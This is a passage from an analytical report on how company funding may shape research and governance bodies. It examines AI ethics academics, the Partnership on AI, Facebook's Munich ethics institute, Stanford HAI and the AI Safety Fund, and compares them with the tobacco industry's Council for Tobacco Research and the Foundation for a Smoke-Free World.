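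| Abdalla and Abdalla | The professor ever had company funding, a company-funded studentship or a company job | 97% of AI ethics professors with a known record |

The 97% figure covers only 33 of the 49 professors Abdalla and Abdalla found who had published on AI ethics, because they could not establish the financial history of the other 16. Of the 33, 32 had some tie to a large technology company, but a student internship was enough to count. Nineteen of the 33, or 58%, had received direct funding from such a company as faculty. Depending on how many of the other 16 had also received it, the share of all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

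Company funding was also about as common among ethics professors as among their colleagues. Among all computer science professors with known funding at the four universities, 52% had received company money directly. The companies may therefore have been paying for computer science in general, with ethics as a small part of it. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academics, but they think the money can distort research even without that intent.

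Ties to industry seem to be growing, though not on every measure. Bosten and Kleinberg found that more than a third of papers in 2024 had a company author, compared with less than a quarter from 2002 to 2018. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of conference papers acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They also found that public and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers from 2018 to 2022, five times as many as companies did.

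### Selection without corruption

A company can bias a field by funding honest researchers who already agree with it, as in the example of the economists and AI licensing. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this process in 2017 and called it industrial selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the effect can grow over time, because funding helps the chosen researchers publish more and win promotion. They can then train more students, who often learn the same methods.

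Suppose that 100 researchers study whether chatbots make people lonelier. Half run two-week experiments and report harm in 20% of their papers. The other half follow users for five years and report harm in 60%, because loneliness builds up slowly. Each researcher publishes two papers a year, so 40% of the field's papers report harm.

A chatbot company now funds everyone who runs short experiments, which lets each of them publish four papers a year instead of two. Suppose also that the field stays at 100 people and that new researchers take up each method in proportion to the papers published with it. The field then changes as follows:

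| Generation | Short experiments | Five-year studies | Papers that report harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 researchers | 50 researchers | 40% |
| First | 50 | 50 | 33% |
| Second | 67 | 33 | 28% |
| Third | 80 | 20 | 24% |
| Fourth | 89 | 11 | 22% |

In the first generation, the short experimenters publish 200 papers, of which 40 report harm, and the others publish 100, of which 60 do. In total, 100 of the 300 papers, or 33%, report harm. A policymaker who counted papers would think the evidence of harm was fading, even though nobody had changed a method or hidden a result.

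Ending the company's funding would not undo the change. If, after the fourth generation, everyone went back to publishing two papers a year, there would still be eight researchers running short experiments for every one running five-year studies, and about 24% of papers would report harm. To restore the balance, a new funder would have to look for researchers who run five-year studies.

The example exaggerates the speed of the process because the company funds half the field. If it funded only 10 of the 50 short experimenters, the share of papers reporting harm would fall from 40% to 38% in the first generation. Public money also slows the process if public funders do not simply reward whoever has published most.

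Some of the evidence on social media research fits this model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Almost all authors with six or more papers in the leading journals had ties to companies. But companies may seek out researchers who are already famous, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the fame or the ties came first.

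### Does money change findings?

The funding effect has at least three possible explanations, and more than one could be true. Researchers may adjust their work to please the funder, the funder may choose researchers who already agree with it, or the funder may back projects that were likely to succeed anyway. A drug company, for example, has good reason to pay for trials of drugs that did well in earlier tests.

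Research on regulatory comments is some of the better evidence that money changes behaviour, because it covers what nonprofits did soon after a grant. But a company that knows a rule is coming could give money to a nonprofit that already planned to support its position. The mismatch between results and conclusions in sponsored drug studies also suggests influence, since the conclusions were more favourable than the data supported, or at least different. This could also reflect selection, if companies choose researchers who are habitually optimistic.

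Influence is easiest to document among a company's employees. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. An academic with a grant has more freedom than an employee, so the documents do not show that Google gave grantees similar instructions.

Companies can also get a favourable result by designing the study themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 paper describes research by Twitter, now X, on whether notes written by users reduce the spread of misleading posts. The company measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. The notes reduced later sharing but had much less effect on the posts' overall spread. Outsiders cannot know how many other designs a company tried before publishing one.

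As a better test, Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. In the chatbot example, each researcher's conclusions would stay the same, because selection only changes who publishes most. If researchers were trying to please the funder, their conclusions would change after they received the money. Awarding company grants by lottery among equally good applicants would be an even more reliable test, because the winners and losers would differ only by chance.

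Until someone runs such tests, it seems reasonable to assume that both influence and selection affect AI research, without estimating the size of either. The drug and tobacco studies make a funding effect in AI governance research plausible, but neither they nor the counts of industry ties show how large it is.

### What industry funding contributes

Company money also pays for good research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more and could pursue more novel and interesting topics. Companies can also give researchers data and equipment that a university could not afford. In social media research, papers with industry ties receive about twice as much attention as others, although this may partly reflect publicity or better access to data.

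Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2017 study of Italian academics by Muscio, Ramaciotti and Rizzo, in which research output rose with industry funding up to a point, beyond which the benefits vanished. The pattern varied between disciplines.

The gain in productivity complicates any defence of industry funding because it drives industrial selection. If company money did not help researchers publish more, choosing agreeable researchers would make little difference to the field. But refusing the money would prevent some useful studies. The argument for an endowment is that it might keep the gain in productivity while removing the company's choice of who receives the money.

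### What an endowment would fix

If researchers soften their findings to get the next grant, their conclusions should become less favourable to the companies soon after an endowment replaces the grants. A before-and-after comparison could show whether this had happened. General-purpose gifts give researchers less independence than an endowment does. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, say that donations to the Columbia energy centre are for general use. The centre can therefore choose how to spend them, but the donors can still decide not to give again.

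If companies mainly select people who already agree with them, the size of the fund matters less than who chooses the first four or five scholars in Wallsten's plan. The founders would have to keep the companies out of those appointments altogether.

Keeping them out might not be enough in a field that company money has already shaped. In the chatbot example, an independent committee that hired the most published researchers would mostly hire people who run short experiments. It would do better to identify the methods and questions the field has neglected and reserve some posts for people who work on them.

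Scholars funded by an endowment would still depend on the companies' technology and on access to their records. Aitken and colleagues examined 100 language-processing papers from a leading 2022 conference and found that 87 used a pre-trained model, a system that someone else had already trained on large amounts of text. Companies make nearly all of these models.

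## Industry-funded AI bodies: the Partnership on AI and the Munich institute

Wallsten writes that industry-funded bodies "gravitate toward consensus", and he proposes the endowment partly to prevent this. In his appendix's inventory of institutions, he supports the claim only with Wikipedia and the website of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies founded in 2016.

The claim could mean several things. Suppose a body with ten members, two of which sell facial recognition software to the police, is deciding what to publish about the software.

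- It might favour its funders, for instance by reporting fewer errors than the software really makes.
- It might limit its guidance to what all ten members accept, such as advice to test the software before using it.
- It might avoid the contested question, which is whether the police should use the software at all.

Another researcher can expose a slanted finding by repeating the study. Bland guidance and silence are harder to expose because they contain nothing false.

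A body that takes no company money can also produce bland guidance if all its members must agree on what it publishes. If it has 100 members and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting a recommendation, the chance that all of them accept it is about 37%. If each has a 95% chance, it is less than 1%. An endowment would not help such a body, because the obstacle is the need for agreement.

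### The Partnership on AI

According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the Partnership on AI received its first funding through multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Foundations and companies now fund it together, and each member company contributes every year. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, which companies cannot earmark for particular projects.

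This rule stops a company from paying for a paper that suits its interests, but the company can still give less the next year, as it could with gifts to Columbia's energy centre.

Companies and nonprofits must have equal numbers of seats on the Partnership on AI's board. Each group started with six, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. If the board decides by majority, the company directors can block any proposal by voting together, but they cannot pass one without nonprofit votes. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, chaired the board in late 2020, when he and the executive director issued *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*.

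The directors approve new members and the overall research plan, but do not decide what individual projects find or recommend. The Partnership says this keeps them from dictating results, even when the findings conflict with the founding companies' profits. The arrangement protects fairly well against slanted findings, but much less against subjects being left unstudied. For example, a director from a company that sells facial recognition has a say in whether the research plan covers that technology, though no formal say over a paper's conclusions.

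No member has a formal veto over guidance either. The Partnership says its members contribute to decisions collectively and no single member can dictate them. Its staff write the policy papers, and in 2020 it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to them, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. Outsiders therefore could not check how much a company had shaped a given paper.

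By then the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits. It had urged governments to create special visas for AI researchers, overseen a competition to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) and published an explanation of facial recognition for policymakers and the public.

The Partnership on AI had also taken at least one firm position, against using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. In April 2020 it published *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, a post about a risk assessment tool for prisoners. The US Bureau of Prisons was using such algorithms to help decide whom to release early during the pandemic.

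The Partnership was therefore willing to criticise a powerful institution, but that institution was a government agency, not a funder. It took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold. Its executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that it had neither produced research nor formed a steering committee on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A week earlier, a committee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that four of the Partnership's founders, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, were monopolies.

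VentureBeat describes no case in which the Partnership publicly criticised one of its funders. The closest example is its work on fairness and transparency, which Lyons said had influenced how companies dealt with those problems internally. She declined to name the participating companies, so readers could not tell whether any of them had faced criticism in private.

Lyons explained the Partnership's silence on facial recognition by saying that it considered each subject separately and took positions where it could have the most impact. Its members were also deeply divided. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had all led or supported bans on facial recognition. A body with such a membership would have found it hard to agree on a position even without corporate funding.

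The vendors' interests may not fully explain the silence either. In June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft had announced temporary halts to their sales of facial recognition to American police. The Partnership could have called for a temporary halt without asking them for much more than they had already promised.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three main reasons:

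- Civil society groups had an increasingly small role in the Partnership.
- It had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of member companies or get them to consult civil society regularly.
- Members' views differed so radically that the Partnership's publications were of little use to it.

Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's publications could never match that position.

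In its letter, Access Now complained of a "lack of consensus" among the Partnership's members. It did not accuse the Partnership of slanting its research or any company of blocking a paper. The complaint supports the idea that the Partnership limited its guidance to what members who still disagreed would accept.

The letter also reflects the view of only one member, which had wanted binding rules from the start. When Access Now joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that governments needed to enforce existing safeguards and create new ones. A voluntary body with technology companies on its board was unlikely to satisfy it. The three other organisations that supported bans were still members when Access Now left, so they may have thought it worth staying to influence the Partnership.

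Lyons replied that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and that changing an industry and getting such different members to agree takes a long time. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake detection competition as evidence of progress. This is weak evidence of influence over companies, because taking part did not require either of them to stop selling anything.

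### The Munich institute

The Technical University of Munich had only one company to satisfy, Facebook. In January 2019, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) described the company's $7.5 million over five years as an "initial" grant. The possibility of a second grant could give the institute a reason to stay on good terms with Facebook.

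The university put the sum at €6.5 million and announced, in the TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence's *Facebook supports research at TUM*, that Facebook was giving it "without further specifications". Bavaria's government repeated this assurance to the state parliament in a document published by the Bayerischer Landtag. It said a university may take company money only if the company cannot influence the content of research, and that the Munich arrangement guaranteed this. But the government was relying on the university's account, because the responsible ministry did not have the contract.

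The contract was confidential until the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* disclosed parts of it. Two terms were especially important:

- After its first payment, Facebook could stop funding the institute at any time without giving a reason.
- Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the university, had to be the director unless Facebook approved someone else in writing.

Knowledge (XXG)'s *TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology* gives the first payment as $1.5 million, but it is a copy of an older Wikipedia article and a weak source for the exact sum. If the figure is right, Facebook was free to withhold the other $6 million, or 80% of what it had announced. In practice, the arrangement was closer to an annual grant than a five-year one.

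The clause about the director is a reserved power over appointments. Such a clause can be innocent, since donors often support a project because they trust the person who will run it. But it contradicts the university's assurance that the money came without further specifications. It also meant that the university had to ask the company before replacing the institute's head if it wanted to keep the money.

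Neither clause gave Facebook a right to see or stop a paper. But if Lütge had published a study that damaged the company, Facebook could have ended its payments without explaining why, and an outsider could not have told whether this was a punishment or an ordinary budget cut. The terms gave Facebook this leverage, but they are not evidence that Facebook ever used it or that anyone at the institute softened a finding because of it.

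The university and its defenders argued that company money is normal. The German federal government said in a reply, published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, that such funding does not call the independence of research into question. Lütge acknowledged that companies sometimes pay for academic guidance to help them avoid regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Facebook funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He argued that Facebook was different because it had made clear it was happy to accept government oversight.

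Critics worried about "ethics washing", in which a company tries to stave off regulation by claiming to act ethically. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, thought industry could legitimately fund ethics research, but said companies should not treat the funding as absolution. Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University, accused the Munich university of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing department.

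A company can get good publicity just by announcing a gift, without influencing any research, and the publicity is more valuable if the institute is independent. An irrevocable endowment would not remove this benefit, and a gift of $250 million would probably attract much more attention than one of $7.5 million.

Facebook's five-year grant ended in about early 2024. It is unclear whether Facebook paid every instalment or what replaced its money. Researchers could test whether the grant influenced the institute by comparing what it published about Facebook before and after the grant ended. More criticism afterwards would suggest that the staff had been holding back, although an institute looking for new company donors might remain cautious.

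### Stanford's promise to donors and critics

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) made a broader promise of independence. In *On Independence and Influence* (2019), its co-director John Etchemendy wrote that no outside body sets the institute's research agenda or determines the outcome or publication of its research. He added that HAI makes its own decisions about employment, policy recommendations and events.

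Stanford's promise about employment would rule out a clause like the one in the Munich contract, which gave Facebook a say over the director. But Stanford's statement comes from the recipient, as the Munich university's did, and the Munich contract contained terms that the university had not mentioned. Readers can rely on such a statement only if they can compare it with the donors' agreements.

HAI also tried to reduce its dependence on any one donor by seeking money from five sources: federal research grants, foundations, individuals, corporate gifts and corporate research grants. But an institute could use all five and still get most of its money from technology companies and people who made their fortunes in them. Etchemendy's statement does not give each source's share.

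Etchemendy also thought it essential for HAI to represent technology companies' views fairly alongside those of their critics. That rule is sensible for a public debate, but in research on the companies it could encourage scholars to present two sides even when the evidence strongly favours one.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. In October 2023, they and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to the AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. When the fund began, it had an intermediary between the companies and the researchers.

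The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy, would run the fund, advised by a committee of outside experts, experts from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian said it also planned to draw on the companies' technical and operational expertise. The companies had therefore handed over the fund's administration but could still advise on it.

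The fund made its first grants, in April 2024, to researchers it had approached rather than through an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money was for research on methods of testing advanced models, and only models that companies had already deployed. Grantees therefore could not use it to test a model before its release, when a bad result could still have delayed it. There may have been good reasons for this restriction, such as the secrecy of unreleased models.

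In May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. It blamed a financial crisis caused by too few new projects and a difficult funding climate for American nonprofits, and mentioned no dispute over the AI Safety Fund. The Forum then took over management of the fund. On its website, the fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. This may help the Forum identify useful technical projects, but the main reason for having an outside administrator had been to keep the developers at a distance.

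In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 new grants from the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $5 million in total. The fund had invited proposals in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge, and received more than 100. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or explain who made the final choice.

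The grants covered subjects such as biological risks, cyberattacks and the supervision of AI agents. Judging by their titles, none of the projects examined whether the companies keep their own safety promises. The companies had set the fund up for technical research, so this is not good evidence of drift. The grantees' findings could also embarrass the funders. SecureBio, for example, received money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and it might find that a funder's product can do so.

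The fund lost its outside administrator without any company having to interfere. Its founders could have reduced this risk by naming an independent successor in advance or by giving the administrator enough money to survive. In July 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a larger scheme with the same weakness. AI companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pool, which would choose and pay the assessors of their models. The paper cited Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, although Meridian had announced more than two months earlier that it was closing.

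### How strong is the evidence of drift?

None of these four cases includes a documented finding that someone slanted their work towards a funder. There is some evidence that the Partnership limited its guidance to what its members could accept, but it comes mainly from one dissatisfied member. The evidence that the Partnership avoided certain subjects is a little stronger, because it stayed silent on two that mattered a great deal to its founders. Even so, a critic can find missing subjects in any organisation's work.

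"Drift" also implies change over time, and the Partnership's early history shows little sign of drift. VentureBeat reported that the Partnership did not begin to take up specific policy questions until more than two years after its founding. By that measure it was becoming bolder, though perhaps not in dealing with its funders.

The most important missing comparison is with similar bodies that take no company money. One candidate is the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of over 30 countries. Wallsten praises its summary of the evidence but complains that it offers no new frameworks, which he attributes to the way large expert panels work. If government-backed panels are also cautious, company money may explain less of the Partnership's caution than he suggests.

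In a proper test, researchers would choose a list of contested questions before looking at what the bodies had published. The list might include police use of facial recognition, licensing of AI developers and the market power of large technology companies. The researchers would then record which bodies had taken a position on each question, comparing company-funded bodies with others of similar size, age and membership. Assessors who did not know which body had written a document would judge how far it favoured the companies. Counts of funding ties, such as Abdalla and Abdalla's figures for ethics professors, cannot replace this test.

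If company-funded bodies turned out to avoid more questions than similar bodies without company money, the case for endowing Wallsten's institute would be stronger. If both groups were equally cautious, letting scholars publish under their own names without anyone else's agreement would be more useful than an endowment, and an institute could do that however it was funded.

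## Two research bodies paid for by tobacco companies

Outsiders have seen little of what AI companies wrote privately about the Partnership on AI or the Munich institute, but lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to hand over internal papers. Those papers show what the companies wanted from the Council for Tobacco Research, a supposedly independent body that they funded from 1954 until it was dissolved in 1998. In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised twelve years of funding to a new body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation's history gives some idea of whether a long pledge can substitute for an endowment.

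### The Council for Tobacco Research

In the early 1950s, several studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses responded on January 4, 1954, with a newspaper advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They disputed the link and promised to fund research into tobacco and health through a new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

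Mark Gehan, a lawyer appointed by a Minnesota court to examine disputed evidence in the state's lawsuit against the industry, reviewed the council's history after hearings in July 1997. His *Report of Special Master* quotes the companies' promise that a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, advised by scientists with no stake in the cigarette business.

The companies largely kept this promise. The first scientific director, Clarence Cooke Little, had been president of the University of Michigan and had managed the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. The Scientific Advisory Board began with seven outside scientists and grew to fifteen. Its members came from universities such as Harvard, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. Company representatives sat on a separate board of directors, which set the council's budget every year.

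Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, explained how it chose grants when he testified for the tobacco companies, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. In the 1990s the process had four steps:

1. Three advisory board members read each preliminary application, and the council invited the best applicants to submit a full one.
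2. Two members wrote detailed reviews of each full application, and the whole board discussed it.
3. The members scored it from 1 to 5 by secret ballot.
4. The scientific director funded the applications with the best average scores, with occasional exceptions to keep a balance between fields.

Gehan found no evidence that the council had stopped any of these grantees from publishing or that any had falsified data. From 1954 to 1996 the council gave about $282 million to some 1,100 scientists, three of whom have won Nobel Prizes. Their projects led to about 6,100 publications, and the US Surgeon General's reports on smoking cited more than 250 of them. Some grantees reported links between smoking and lung cancer or emphysema. The council's firewall was stronger than the one the AI Safety Fund has described, since the Frontier Model Forum has not named the fund's reviewers.

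### How sound research helped the industry

The companies' papers suggest that they valued the council mainly for other reasons. In 1974 the research director of Lorillard, one of the companies, wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research programmes for purposes such as public relations, politics and litigation, rather than to meet specific scientific goals. A handwritten note, apparently by the council's chairman, called the council the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy".

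The companies could benefit whatever the grantees found, because continuing research let them say that the question of smoking and health was still open. In a 1978 memo, a Philip Morris executive recorded an industry lawyer's advice to keep spending on research to show that the companies did not consider the case against smoking closed. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, had already said in a 1970 advertisement that after more than 20 years and millions of dollars of research, smoking and health was still "a question".

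The choice of subjects also helped. Liggett, the only major cigarette company that did not join in 1954, told visiting British scientists in 1958 that hardly any of the projects dealt directly with smoking and lung cancer. In 1967, during Liggett's few years as a member, its research director complained that most projects had only a "peripheral connection to tobacco use".

A study of how cells divide can be excellent science and may eventually help to explain cancer, but it would not have helped a smoker in 1960 decide whether to quit. Suppose the advisory board receives 100 equally good applications, 80 on cell biology and 20 comparing the health of smokers and non-smokers. If it funds a quarter of each group, cell biologists get 20 of the 25 grants. Most of the money has then gone to questions that do not threaten cigarette sales, even though nobody on the board has protected the industry.

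The pathologist Emanuel Rubin, who gave evidence for the companies, rejected this criticism. He said the early grants had focused on cigarette smoke and its components, which contradicts Liggett's account. The council had later moved towards basic biology along with the rest of science, and Rubin would have criticised it if it had not. Gehan concluded that the evidence rebutted the charge that the board had set out to give the industry cover or had funded false or irrelevant research, but he said he could not evaluate the science himself. The council's grants are harder to fault than the passive-smoking reviews in Barnes and Bero's study, where authors' industry ties strongly predicted their conclusions.

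According to McAllister, the council could not pay for research on cigarette design or on whether some brands were more harmful than others. He understood the reason to be antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may do together. The legal concern may have been genuine, but the rule kept the council from funding a comparison that would have mattered to smokers and to each company's sales.

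From 1978 to 1982, the council's lawyers also reviewed proposals on how nicotine affects the central nervous system. The council's witnesses again cited antitrust law. Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the advisory board, was annoyed enough in 1978 to suggest the name "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". Ten years later he testified that he would have resigned if he had known the companies had a role in approving grants. He may have seen the lawyers as a nuisance rather than a threat to the board's independence.

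### The lawyers' special projects

From about 1966 to 1990, the council also administered "special projects" that the companies' litigation lawyers chose. These had a separate budget, and the advisory board did not review them, although the scientific director had to confirm each one's scientific merit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994), lawyers gave such grants to scores of scientists and organisations during the 1970s and 1980s. Frontline's *Science to Order* reports that one project, on measuring people's exposure to second-hand smoke, had a budget of $855,000.

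Several recipients swore that nobody had interfered with their methods or publications, and Gehan found no evidence that anyone had. But the lawyers decided which projects to start and continue, and Gehan concluded that they had picked projects for their "favorable prospects". This was the same kind of selection as in the example of the economists and AI licensing.

The council told recipients to acknowledge its support by calling their work a "Special Project". Gehan thought that only industry insiders would realise the advisory board had not sponsored the work, and that other readers would assume supposedly neutral scientists had chosen it. An endowed AI institute could have the same problem if companies paid for extra projects under its name. Its firewall would have to cover every source of money, not just the endowment.

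The companies also kept their own views from the public. When three British industry scientists toured American tobacco companies and research bodies in 1958, all but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1962 a scientist at R.J. Reynolds described the evidence against cigarette smoke as "overwhelming". In 1984 the company's chairman was still telling television viewers that nobody knew whether cigarettes cause cancer.

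Internal papers mention a "gentleman's agreement" not to run biological experiments on smoke in company laboratories. According to a 1970 memo by a British American Tobacco scientist, the president of Philip Morris complained after learning that Reynolds was running such studies, and Reynolds closed its biological section. Gehan doubted it was a coincidence that the companies had all avoided significant research of their own.

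### The end of the council

In June 1997 the companies agreed with several state attorneys general to support legislation that would dissolve the council, and its chairman suspended new grants. The legislation failed, but the companies agreed to close the council anyway when they settled the Minnesota case in May 1998. Later that year they made the same commitment to other states in the Master Settlement Agreement. McAllister, then the scientific director, learned about the Minnesota settlement from either the council's lawyers or the news.

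The council was formally dissolved on November 6, 1998, and paid its existing grantees the rest of their money by the following March. The advisory board's scientists had scored grant applications carefully, but they had no say over whether the council survived. After the closure, individual companies started their own research programmes, according to *Old ways, new means*, an article on tobacco funding after the settlement. In its 2006 *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred Philip Morris USA and several other companies from "reconstituting the form or function" of the council.

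### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017, Philip Morris International promised the new foundation $80 million a year for twelve years, starting in 2018. The total of $960 million was more than three times what the council had distributed in four decades, without adjusting for inflation. The foundation was meant to support research on alternatives to cigarettes and to advance "tobacco harm reduction", which means moving smokers to products that may do less damage. The company sold such a product, IQOS, which heats tobacco instead of burning it.

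The foundation defended itself by pointing to its bylaws. The World Economic Forum's *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* says these prevented Philip Morris International from influencing how the foundation spent money or what it worked on. They also gave the foundation an independent research agenda, ownership of its data and freedom to publish. The foundation expected to attract other funders, but its tax returns up to 2023 listed only Philip Morris International, according to TobaccoTactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*.

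The bylaws dealt with interference after the founding, but the most important choices came earlier. The foundation's purpose and its first president, Derek Yach, were chosen in private negotiations that the company paid for. Yach then appointed the board members, who received $50,000 a year, according to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of news coverage of the foundation.

Under the pledge agreement, the company could also stop paying if the foundation "rescinded, amended or modified" its purpose, TobaccoTactics reports. The McCabe Centre, which works on law and cancer, objected that this purpose excluded work on preventing people from starting to smoke or helping them quit without a substitute product. Both kinds of work could reduce smoking but would not sell IQOS devices.

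### Whether the pledge worked like an endowment

In some ways, the twelve-year pledge was much closer to an endowment than to an annual grant. The foundation could plan years ahead, and the purpose clause did not let the company stop paying merely because it disliked a paper. But the long pledge gave the company more leverage over the foundation's purpose than an annual grant would have.

Suppose that after two years the foundation's board had decided to concentrate on helping people quit without nicotine products. It would have received $160 million on the original schedule, with $800 million still to come. Changing its purpose would have put all $800 million at risk. If the company had instead made a separate $80 million grant each year, it could have withheld only the next $80 million.

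The company could have given up this leverage for less than the headline sum. At a 4% return, about $751 million paid at the start would have covered twelve year-end payments of $80 million, making the foundation a spend-down fund.

The pledge also proved easy to renegotiate, so in practice it was closer to a large grant than to an endowment. The foundation and the company amended the agreement in September 2020, less than three years after the payments were due to begin. In September 2023, about halfway through the twelve years, the foundation announced that the agreement was ending.

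Philip Morris International made a final payment when the arrangement ended, and in May 2024 the foundation became Global Action to End Smoking. The payment probably did more for the foundation's independence than the new name, because the company could no longer withhold the money. But the company had paid for everything the foundation had built up by then, including its staff and its network of grantees.

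### Refusals and the foundation's research

Most public health bodies rejected the foundation without waiting to see how well its bylaws worked. The World Health Organization said in 2017 that it would not work with the foundation. *Public health round-up* reported that the organisation refused again in early 2019, when the foundation proposed a partnership, and urged governments to do the same. In January 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said their schools would not collaborate with the foundation. They regarded its money as tobacco industry money, according to *Heated tobacco products*, an article on the industry's strategy.

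STOP, an anti-tobacco campaign group, reported that prominent journals refused the foundation's papers and that at least eight senior figures, including four board members, left the foundation in its first two years.

These refusals were based on who the funder was, and did not depend on finding errors in particular studies. That was understandable after the council's history, but it meant that a good study from the foundation would have reached fewer of the people who could use it, so even perfect bylaws would not have made the project succeed.

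The most systematic study of the foundation's work is *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, by Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023). They compared material on the foundation's activities from 2017 to 2021 with a list of methods that companies have used to influence science. They found "marked similarities", including the production of research friendly to the tobacco industry.

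Their study does not show whether the foundation's findings were wrong. The researchers checked the foundation against a list of corporate tactics, some of which an ordinary foundation that promotes a cause might also use. A stronger test would compare the foundation's studies of heated tobacco and similar products with independent studies of the same products. Legg and her colleagues work at the University of Bath, whose tobacco research group runs TobaccoTactics, so the two sources are not independent.

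The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris Phony Foundation* went further, alleging that the foundation worked closely with the company to promote the company's products. If that is true, the firewall failed completely. But the campaign opposed the foundation from the beginning, and its allegation needs stronger evidence than the similarities Legg and colleagues found.

### The two bodies compared

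| Means of influence | Council for Tobacco Research | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of money | Company directors set the budget every year | Twelve-year pledge, amended after three years and ended after about six |
| Appointments | Company representatives as directors, and retired tobacco executives as chairmen until 1991 | First president emerged from talks the company paid for, then appointed the board |
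| Mandate | Tobacco and health, but not cigarette design or comparisons of brands | Alternatives to cigarettes, with payment depending on an unchanged purpose |
| Choice of researchers and questions | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, company lawyers for special projects | The foundation, under bylaws that excluded the company |
| Access to data | Grantees ran their own studies, while companies kept internal evidence private | The foundation owned the data from its own work |
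| Value of the asset given | Cash from the companies, not shares | Cash from the company, not shares |

The council had the better safeguard for choosing individual grants, at least outside the special projects, while the foundation was better protected against an annual threat to its budget. Neither body's founders were independent of the industry, and in both cases the companies got a mandate that suited them.

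An endowment would have helped the council's scientists more than the foundation's. With their own money and control of the board of directors, they could have refused to administer the lawyers' projects, and the council might have survived the settlement. An endowed foundation with the same purpose would still have studied alternatives to cigarettes.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Critics of AI companies often compare them with tobacco companies, as Abdalla and Abdalla do in their study of academic funding. The historian Allan Brandt gives a reason to take the comparison seriously. In *Inventing conflicts of interest* (2012), he argues that the tobacco industry manufactured scientific controversy by giving academics conflicts of interest, and that several other industries later followed its approach.

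The tobacco comparison is most useful for showing what a company can gain from a research body without corrupting anyone. An AI company that wants to delay a law could tell legislators to wait for the findings of an institute it had endowed. It could do so even if the institute's scholars were honest and favoured the law.

Antitrust law could cause similar problems. If AI companies jointly ran a research fund, their lawyers might advise it not to compare the companies' products, just as the council could not compare cigarette brands. Yet Wallsten wants his institute to assess whether different companies' safety frameworks work. An endowment would probably make such assessments easier, because the companies would not run anything together after the gift.

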